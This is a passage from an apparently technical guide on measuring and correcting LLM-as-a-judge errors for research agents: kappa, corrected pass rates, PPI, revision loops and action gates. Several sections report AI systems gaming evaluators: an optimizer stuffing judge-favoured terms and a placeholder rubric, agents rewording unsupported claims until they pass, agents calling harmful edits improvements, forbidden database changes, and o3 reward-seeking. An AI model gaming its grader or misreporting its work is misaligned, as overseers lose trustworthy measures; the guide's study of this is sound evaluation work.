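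Looking only at disputed items also gives a judge a misleading advantage over human raters. An item counts as disputed because its raters' scores differ, so their agreement on it is low by construction, while the judge's scores play no part in the selection. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4 Turbo beat the human comparison by 0.43. He et al. then put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to select the disputed summaries. That person beat the human comparison by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 Turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30.

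In all nine overall comparisons, the best judge from the original research scored below the matching human figure, though on readability the gap could be chance. Newer models didn't reliably close these gaps. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on the reasons for code changes, below GPT-4's 0.75. Their prompts were ones earlier researchers had chosen for older models, which may have lowered their scores. The scores also concern matters of taste, such as whether a summary is concise, and people would probably agree more often on whether a passage contains a number.

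When two people label each claim, the developer can average the judge's agreement with each person and compare that average with the two people's agreement with each other. On the commit messages, GPT-4's average agreement with people is 0.65, and people's agreement with each other is 0.69. Holding one person out and comparing them with a panel requires more labelers, so the developer could add three or four for a subset of perhaps 50 claims.

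It also helps to report the judge's errors separately for claims that both people agreed on from the start. Disagreeing with the final label may be reasonable when the claim was disputed, but a judge that contradicts two people who agreed independently is probably wrong. Even when all three raters gave a code summary the same score, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with them ranged from 0.18 to 0.68, depending on the quality being rated and the programming language.

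### Why no single kappa is high enough

*Judge's Verdict* shows why a developer should measure agreement instead of correlation. A judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low can correlate almost perfectly with human scores while rarely matching them. Of the 54 judges that Han and colleagues tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those passed a test based on kappa, a measure of agreement.

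That test asks how far a judge's kappa lies from the average between pairs of people:

z = (judge's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Judges with z between −1 and 1 count as "human-like", and those above 1 as "super-consistent". The data don't support labels this strong. Three people form only three pairs, too few for a reliable standard deviation, and the four "super-consistent" judges had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, barely above the human average of 0.801. The number of judges that qualify also depends on the cut-off, rising from 18 at 0.5 to 33 at 1.96. The plain kappas are more informative, and they show that many judges came close to the level of agreement between humans on this task.

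Even a plain kappa can't serve as a universal pass mark. A widely used scale calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Compare the judge from the example above with a stricter one whose two error rates are the other way round:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| False pass rate | 30% | 8% |
| False fail rate | 8% | 30% |
| Kappa if 50% of claims are good | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Kappa if 95% of claims are good | 0.39 | 0.17 |

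With equal numbers of good and bad claims, both judges' kappas count as "substantial" agreement, although one judge accepts almost four times as many bad claims as the other. When bad claims are rare, both kappas fall even though the judges behave the same way, and the judge that catches more errors gets the lower kappa. A requirement should therefore set a maximum false pass rate and a maximum false fail rate, each with a margin of error.

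### Correcting the pass rate

Once both error rates are known, they can correct the judge's overall pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The claims a judge passes are a mixture of good claims that it rightly passes and bad ones that it wrongly passes:

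observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Here the true rate is the share of claims that are actually good. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

observed pass rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

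Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 60% of an agent's 400 cited claims. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.62, or 48%. At that rate, about 194 of the claims are good and 206 are bad. The judge would pass 178 of the good ones and 62 of the bad ones, for a total of 240, which is 60% of 400.

The correction can raise or lower the score. This judge overestimates an agent's pass rate when the true rate is below 79%, because false passes then outnumber false fails, and underestimates it when the true rate is above 79%.

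The corrected rate is uncertain because the 400 claims are a sample and so are the labeled ones. With p for the observed rate, θ for the corrected rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the standard error is

SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

where n is the number of judged claims, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labeled bad and good claims. In the example,

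SE = √(0.00060 + 0.00056 + 0.00017) / 0.62 = 0.059

A simple 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected estimate of 48%, from about 37% to 60%. Without the correction, the developer would have reported 60%, with an interval of 55% to 65% that excludes 48%. Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly adjusted interval that works better with few labels. Here it runs from 36% to 60%.

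More than half of the uncertainty comes from the labels, so judging 4,000 claims instead of 400 would shrink the margin only from 12 points to 9. The formula also treats the claims as independent, but claims in one report often share a source or a misunderstanding, which makes the true margin wider. A developer can allow for this by recalculating the result many times on random selections of whole reports.

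In simulations with a judge much like this one, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on human votes for six chatbots, using a tenth of the votes as labels, and it reduced the error for all six. However, the labels for each chatbot came from comparisons involving that same chatbot.

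The corrected pass rate is accurate only if the two error rates are. For the judge that did well on planted errors, with a sensitivity of 0.92, using a specificity of 0.84 would correct a 60% pass rate to 58%, but using its real specificity of 0.51 would correct it to 26%. The formula can also give an impossible answer. If the example judge passed only 25% of an agent's claims, the corrected rate would be −8%, because a judge with a 30% false pass rate should pass about 30% of claims even if every one is bad. A small negative number can be due to chance, but a large one suggests that the error rates don't apply to this agent.

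### Comparing two agents

Suppose the same judge passes 70% of a second agent's 400 claims. The corrected rate is 0.40 / 0.62, or 65%. Judging errors had narrowed the gap between the agents, and the correction widens it from 10 points to 16. The evidence for a difference is no stronger, though, because the correction increases the margin of error by the same factor. The interval for the corrected gap runs from about 5 to 27 points.

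These calculations assume the judge has the same error rates on both agents. If the second agent's mistakes are subtler, and the judge catches only 50% of them instead of 70%, the agent's corrected rate is 0.20 / 0.42, or 48%, and the gap disappears.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when developers share one set of error rates between two models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions whose right answers were known. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge:

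| Method | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the judge's raw verdicts scored it well below the other model, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, reversed the ranking in the same way, with a shared-correction estimate of −21.8.

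Youden's J, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, shows the cause. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies every error. The judge in the worked example has a J of 0.62, so its correction magnifies errors much less.

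Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two. This would have revealed the problem with the biology comparison in advance, but not the problem with the math comparison. In math, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still gave a confident wrong answer. The experiment covers two small models, and the biology case is extreme, but it is strong evidence against sharing error rates by default, especially when two agents are close.

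### Labeling a random sample instead

Prediction-powered inference, which the International Network's guide also suggests, uses labels from the agent under test to measure how far the judge's average is off:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all claims + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labeled claims)

Suppose people label 100 random claims from the first agent and pass 47, while the judge passes 59 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is 12 points too high, so subtracting 12 points from its 60% pass rate on all the claims gives 48%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate poorly with the human labels. If the judge is useless, PPI++ relies on the human labels, whereas the correction formula fails.

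In Fiedler's math comparison, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points, close to the truth. In biology it estimated 14.9, which has the right sign but is three times too large, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excludes the true value. PPI++ did better than the other methods, but the judge was too poor for it to correct the biology comparison.

Prediction-powered inference needs labeled claims that resemble the agent's own, with the same share of good ones. In the set of 100 good and 100 bad claims, the judge passes 61% and people pass 50%. Subtracting that 11-point difference from the second agent's 70% gives 59% instead of 65%, because the second agent has a larger share of good claims than the labeled set. Lee and colleagues' correction avoids this error by using the judge's separate error rates for good and bad claims, so it suits labeled sets with extra bad claims, provided that those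 error rates are the same on the agent's claims.

If people can label a random sample from the agent, they may not need the correction at all. These are the margins of error for 200 labels when the true rate is 48%:

| How the developer uses 200 labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correct the judge's verdicts on 400 other claims | 12 points |
| Report the human labels alone | 7 points |
| Combine them with verdicts on 400 other claims, using PPI++ | 6 points |

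The correction does worst because it uses the labels only to learn about the judge and ignores the information they contain about the agent. Lee and colleagues show that, even with unlimited verdicts, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items must be right at least 85% of the time for its corrected verdicts to be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

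For a single measurement, labeling a random sample is better. Correcting the judge's scores becomes worthwhile when one set of labels serves many measurements of the same agent, such as its weekly failure rate.

### When to test again

Error rates belong to a particular combination of judge, rubric, agent and subject. Some changes call for new labels, while others only require running the judge again on the old ones:

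| What has changed | Are the old labels still usable? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model or version | Yes | Run the new judge on the labeled claims |
| Wording of the rubric | Yes, if a pass still means the same thing | Run the judge on labels that nobody used for tuning |
| Definition of a pass | No | Label the claims again |
| Agent's model, prompts or search method | Not for error rates | Label claims from the new agent |
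| Subject matter | Not for error rates | Label claims on the new subject |

Fiedler's results show why a judge needs to be tested again on a new subject. When the same judge (Gemma 4 31B) graded the same model (Gemma 3), J was 0.64 in math and 0.18 in biology. A developer who had tested the judge only on math would not have known that it performed much worse in biology.

Running the judge on a fixed set of labeled and planted claims every week or two is a cheap way to notice an unannounced update to its model. Because the claims stay the same, a change in scores larger than the usual variation between runs must come from the judge or the software around it.

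New versions of the agent are the hardest case, because they may arrive every few weeks and each one needs fresh labels. A small sample of labels can miss a large drop in the judge's accuracy. Suppose a developer has 100 labeled bad claims from the old agent and 50 from the new one. If the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50, enough to erase the 16-point gap in the example, a standard significance test will detect the fall only about two times in three. When a decision depends on which agent is better, the developer needs a full set of labels for each.

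## Acting on a verdict while the agent is still running

A developer can respond to a failed check by recording it, warning the reader, asking the agent for a revision, blocking the claim or action, or sending it to a person. The right response depends on how often the judge's fail verdicts are correct and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

The judge in the worked example above has a false pass rate of 30% and a false fail rate of 8%. If 10 of a report's 100 citations are bad, this judge catches 7 of them and passes 3. It also flags about 7 of the 90 good citations, so about half of its flags are wrong. Real judges can be this inaccurate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated checkers, cites a language model that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems.

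| Response | The 7 bad claims it flags | The 7 good claims it flags | Makes sense when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Stay in the report | Stay in the report | The judge is untested, or only the failure rate matters |
| Warn the reader | Stay, with a warning | Lose some of the reader's trust | The reader can easily check the source |
| Ask for a revision | May improve | May get worse | The agent has the source, and edits are easy to undo |
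| Block | Go no further | Go no further | A bad item does much more harm than a missing one |
| Send to a person | Get corrected | Go through after a delay | Both kinds of mistake are expensive |

Acting on a flag is worthwhile if

share of flags that are right × harm prevented > share of flags that are wrong × harm caused

When half the flags are right, acting on them is worthwhile if acting on a bad claim prevents more harm than acting on a good one causes. Deleting the flagged claims may not meet this test, but sending them to a person easily does, since the person reads 14 claims instead of 100. The required ratio of harm prevented to harm caused also depends on the agent's quality. If only 2 of the 100 citations are bad, about 15% of the flags are right, and the harm prevented has to be more than five times the harm caused. If 30 are bad, 79% of the flags are right.

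Blocking a whole report because one citation fails is almost never sensible with a judge like this. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a report with 60 citations, all good, would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

The three bad claims that pass are never flagged, so no response to a flag can catch them. Where a false pass could injure someone, as with a drug dose, a person has to check the claim whatever the verdict.

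### Revision loops

In a revision loop, a failed claim goes back to the agent with the judge's rationale, the agent changes something, and the judge grades the new version. The loop stops when the claim passes or the agent runs out of attempts. For the long-term claim about the blood pressure drug, the agent could narrow the wording to 12 weeks and mild hypertension, look for a longer trial, or drop the claim.

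NIST plans to build loops of this kind. In its April slides, it calls the current probes "static" and proposes turning them into "dynamic verifiers", which would give the agent structured feedback to correct itself before it finalizes a report. The idea comes from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a training method in which an automatic verifier scores a model's attempts. NIST describes such verifiers as objective and scalable. That description fits a program that checks a sum or runs a test suite better than it fits a judge with a rubric, because such a judge makes the mistakes described in the earlier sections.

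NIST also lists measuring how much the agent's accuracy and grounding improve as a next step. The pass rate of the same probes would be a poor measure, because a pass means something different once the probes' verdicts feed back into the agent's run.

### Passing on the third attempt

Suppose no source supports a claim, and the agent resubmits it until it passes. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three passes is

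1 − 0.7³ = 66%

Good claims gain much less, because nearly all of them pass the first time. With 10 bad claims in 100, the figures are:

| Attempts allowed | Bad claims accepted | Good claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 92% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 51% | 99.4% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 66% | 99.9% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 97% | 100% | 9.7% |

After ten attempts, the judge has filtered out almost nothing, although every accepted claim has a pass in the audit trail.

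Rerunning a judge until it passes an answer raises the false pass rate. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a checker that is wrong a quarter of the time. Accepting an answer if any of three checks passes it raises the false pass rate to 58%, while requiring a majority of three lowers it to 16%. For the example judge, a majority of three would give a false pass rate of 22% and a false fail rate of 2%. A developer who wants to run the judge more than once should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

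These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, and they usually aren't. If the mistakes depend entirely on the claim, an unchanged claim gets the same verdict every time, and its chance of acceptance stays at 30%. Many judges are close to this, such as the small customer-service judge that repeated 98.2% of its verdicts. In an intermediate case, a judge might always pass a quarter of the bad claims and pass each of the others 6.7% of the time. Its false pass rate is still 30% on one attempt, but rises only to 39% over three.

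An agent in a revision loop changes the text before resubmitting it, though. Each new wording gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, and the agent can learn from the rationale which wording to avoid. The real chance of acceptance could therefore be above or below 66%.

Correlated mistakes also make majority votes less useful. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested votes among calls to eight language model judges. On a mathematics benchmark, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, because more than half of the calls tended to accept the same wrong answers. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

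### When another attempt helps

Retrying is much safer when the new attempt has a real chance of being right. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the share of accepted answers that are wrong when an agent makes a fresh attempt after each rejection:

wrong share = e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × (1 − r))

Here e is the chance that a fresh attempt is wrong, f is the false pass rate and r is the false fail rate. If 10% of fresh attempts are wrong, 3.5% of the attempts the example judge accepts will be wrong, however many attempts the agent needs. A careless slip, such as copying 16 mmHg for 6 mmHg, is probably equally likely on each fresh attempt.

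A claim that no source supports is different, because nearly every new attempt will be wrong too. If 90% of attempts are wrong, about 75% of those the judge finally accepts are wrong. The sensible policy is to allow one or two revisions and then drop the claim or send it to a person. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being wrong. But when Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of calculations, they found that this chance varied sharply between steps.

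A loop also can't repair a mistake that the check misses. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models could retry a task until an answer passed a set of visible checks. Separate final tests, run after the experiment ended, failed 25 of the 69 accepted answers from one model and 11 of the 62 from the other. Most of these wrong answers had passed the visible checks on the first attempt, so the models never retried them. The visible checks never rejected a correct answer, so a developer who looked only at the rejected answers would have thought the checks were perfect.

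Loops can still produce real improvements. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) describes a method that keeps the best initial answer, repairs the best two, generates one more using a new approach, then chooses among the results. This method beat choosing from the initial answers in many settings, and sometimes found a correct solution when every initial answer was wrong. The tests used programming and reasoning benchmarks, where a new attempt often has a fair chance of being right.

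For research agents, the most relevant test is in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, which tried three repairs on short briefs by a small model. One dropped the claims that a checker found unsupported, another rewrote them, and the last attached different citations. A separate model, from a different family than the checker, graded the results on 63 research questions:

| Version | Cited claims supported | Human author's references cited | Product of the two |
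|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 43.7% | 38.5% | 16.8% |
| Unsupported claims dropped | 68.9% | 26.7% | 18.4% |
| Weak claims rewritten | 65.9% | 29.9% | 19.7% |
| Citations reattached | 67.2% | 27.5% | 18.5% |

All three repairs made the remaining claims more faithful but lost relevant sources. The product of the two measures rose slightly each time, but the paper reports no significance test for the difference and concludes that no repair beat the original draft. The gain in faithfulness is more credible than usual because the checker that drove the repairs didn't grade them, though nobody compared the grader with human labels on these papers. A developer who tracked only faithfulness would have seen a gain of more than 20 points and missed the lost sources.

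### An optimizer that adapted to its judge

The loops above revise one answer at a time. An optimizer instead rewrites the agent's standing instructions, tests each version and keeps the one with the best score, so anything it learns about the judge affects every later answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such optimizers on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review.

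In one case, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human contract reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain terms. The optimizer changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects in contracts. The optimizer had not been given the judge's weighting, but arrived at the terms because adding them was an easier way to raise the score than improving the analysis.

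In another case, the optimizer was rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 code quality scores closer to reference scores. One version replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any scores, and the software filled in a 3 for every quality. The reference scores were mostly closer to 3 than to the old judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the placeholder version. Only a human audit caught the mistake. Treating unreadable replies as missing would have prevented it.

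Bad labels can do similar damage. A data import fault had marked some contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge counted this as an error, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The fault would have produced a few wrong scores in a one-off evaluation, but in the loop it made the agent worse.

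Wahi also reports six rounds of tuning the code judge:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches, of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Extra checking steps | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a second kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

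Only the last change ended the plateau. It kept the rubric's wording but made the judge write its rationale before its score. This plausibly helped because a model writes in order, so a score written first can't draw on the rationale.

The evidence for asking for the rationale first is thin, however. The improvement is five more matches than in round 5 and three more than at the start, with each version run once. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code collections, and a model tuned to their scores labeled the other 39. The account is one practitioner's report on private systems, all using a single family of models. It shows convincingly that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. Asking for the rationale first takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth doing anyway.

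Wahi's main remedy is to block any change that fails a simple mechanical check, even if the judge approves it. For example, software confirms that the new instructions still ask for output in the required format. Wahi also hides a set of held-out cases from the optimizer. On the largest set of contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi regards this as good evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain is only two cases. A language model judge graded the held-out cases too, so the results could show whether the optimizer had memorized the tuning cases, but not whether it had learned to match the judge's preferences.

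Training can build the same tendency into a model itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a reinforcement learning run without safety training sided more often with what they believed their grader wanted.

### When the evidence is outside the text

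A judge may also fail because nothing it reads contains the answer. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to increase signups. Simulated users, which the agent couldn't reach, determined the number of signups. After each edit, a gate decided whether to keep the change. Each kind of gate controlled three runs of six edits.

The agent described all 54 of its edits as improvements, but 56% of them failed to increase signups. Park and Choi compared three gates:

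| What the gate relied on | Harmful edits accepted | Real improvements rejected | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | 100% | 0% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and edits | 40% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| The simulated signups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

The site started with 33.3 signups, so all three loops helped. But when the agent's own account decided which edits to keep, signups peaked at 95 and then fell as the loop accepted harmful edits. The stronger model had the full text of the files, a record of its past verdicts, and instructions to demand evidence and reject by default. It still accepted a concise testimonial that reduced signups by 10. Its reasons were often sensible, but nothing it could read showed how these particular users would respond.

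Success on a second task meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having an email field. The same judge made no mistakes on this task, which suggests that its errors on the first task came from the missing evidence, not a general inability to judge.

The samples are tiny. The 40% is 4 of 10 harmful edits, and the 37.5% is 3 of 8 improvements. The simulated users also followed a formula that Park and Choi wrote, and real visitors might have liked the testimonial.

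The signup gate has a perfect record because it accepts an edit only when signups rise, and signups are also what the study measures. Such a gate would also accept an edit that removes the email verification step. Signups rose when the agent tried this, but the stronger model rejected the edit on the grounds that it would only add unverified users. That objection is reasonable, but the signup count doesn't distinguish verified users from unverified ones.

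A faithfulness probe has more of the evidence it needs than the judge on the website task, because the claim and the passage contain most of it. Judging whether a whole report is correct, or helps its reader make a good decision, requires evidence outside the text. A loop that optimizes for a judge's opinion of overall quality is therefore riskier than one that checks whether a number matches its source.

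### Gates before an action

Im tested gates on hard-to-undo actions, such as canceling a flight, in the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

The study first compared several ways of evaluating finished episodes. Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database with the correct one. A simpler change check asks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one happened. The judges read the full transcripts. On the 120 episodes with human labels, the results were:

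| Evaluator | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden changes caught, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 11 | 9 |
| Change check | 76.6% | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the airline's or shop's policy | 58.0% | 11 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 1 | 1 |

The change check uses no model and did about as well as the best judge. It can't verify that the agent made the right change, and it missed 25 episodes in which a change was due but the agent got the content or timing wrong. It also relies on the benchmark's answers to determine whether a change was due. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request, but whether an airline should allow a cancellation depends on the fare and the timing, so someone would have to turn much of the policy into code.

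The gates had to work without those answers. Before each change, GPT-4.1 mini read a digest of the conversation and decided whether the evidence justified the change. Im tested three responses to a rejection:

- record it and let the change go ahead
- ask the agent to revise up to twice, then let the last version go ahead
- ask for revisions, then block the change if it still fails

Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 58 of 300 airline episodes and 2 of 240 retail episodes. Im compared these runs with runs of the same tasks under the blocking gate. With GPT-4.1 mini as the airline agent, only the ungated run had a forbidden change in 11 pairs, and only the gated run had one in 4. The gate seemed to do harm with GPT-4.1 as the retail agent, where only the ungated run passed the change check in 17 pairs and only the gated run passed in 4. Neither difference was statistically significant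 after Im corrected for the study's eight comparisons.

The retail result is still a useful warning, because Im traced two of the failures to the digest, which kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, an order's status appeared at character 950, and the gate rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because the status was missing from the digest. In the other, the digest had dropped the step in which the customer proved their identity, and the agent eventually gave up. Retail tool results were longer than 800 characters 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the airline. Im didn't fix the digest and rerun the test, so it isn't clear how many of the 17 failures the digest caused.

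The 240 retail episodes also contained only two forbidden changes, so a gate with even a small false fail rate would stop more legitimate changes than forbidden ones. Before letting the gate block anything, a developer can have it only record its verdicts, count how many of its rejections are right, and confirm that it receives the evidence it needs. The ordinary judge wouldn't have revealed the problem, since it passed both episodes that the gate had spoiled.

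### Keeping one measure out of the loop

As a working rule, any of these systems that uses a probe to steer the agent also needs a separate measure of whether the agent has improved. The agent, the optimizer and the stopping rule must never receive that measure's verdicts.

The example with 100 citations shows why. Before any revision, the judge passes about 86 of them. Suppose the agent revises the 14 flagged claims until they all pass. It repairs 4 of the 7 bad ones, rewords the other 3 until they pass, and turns 1 of the 7 good ones bad. The report still contains 7 bad claims: the 3 that the judge never flagged, the 3 that were only reworded, and the 1 that used to be good. The judge's pass rate has risen from 86% to 100%, but the true share of good claims has risen only from 90% to 93%. The pass rate would also have reached 100% if the agent had only reworded all 7 of the flagged bad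 claims.

Correcting the pass rate with the judge's known error rates doesn't solve this. The formula from the previous section turns 100% into an impossible 113%, because those error rates apply to claims graded once, and these claims were revised until they passed.

Human labels can show whether the loop reduces bad claims. The loop changes only the flagged claims, and the audit trail keeps both versions, so people can grade the old and new versions in random order without knowing which is which. Ten reports like the example would give about 140 pairs, with 40 claims improved and 10 made worse, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing separate random samples from reports with and without the loop would take many more labels, about 1,350 claims from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% bad claims to 7%.

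The labelers should also grade neighboring sentences whose meaning an edit might have changed, and count the claims the agent dropped. The evaluation also needs a coverage check, because deleting every difficult claim would make a report more faithful but less useful.

A second judge is a cheaper unseen measure and can run on every report. It should come from a different model family and use a differently worded rubric. Even so, judges share many mistakes, so its verdicts still need an occasional comparison with human labels. It also stops being unseen once anyone acts on its verdicts. If a developer uses its scores to choose between versions of the loop, those scores influence the agent too, and the next comparison needs fresh human labels.
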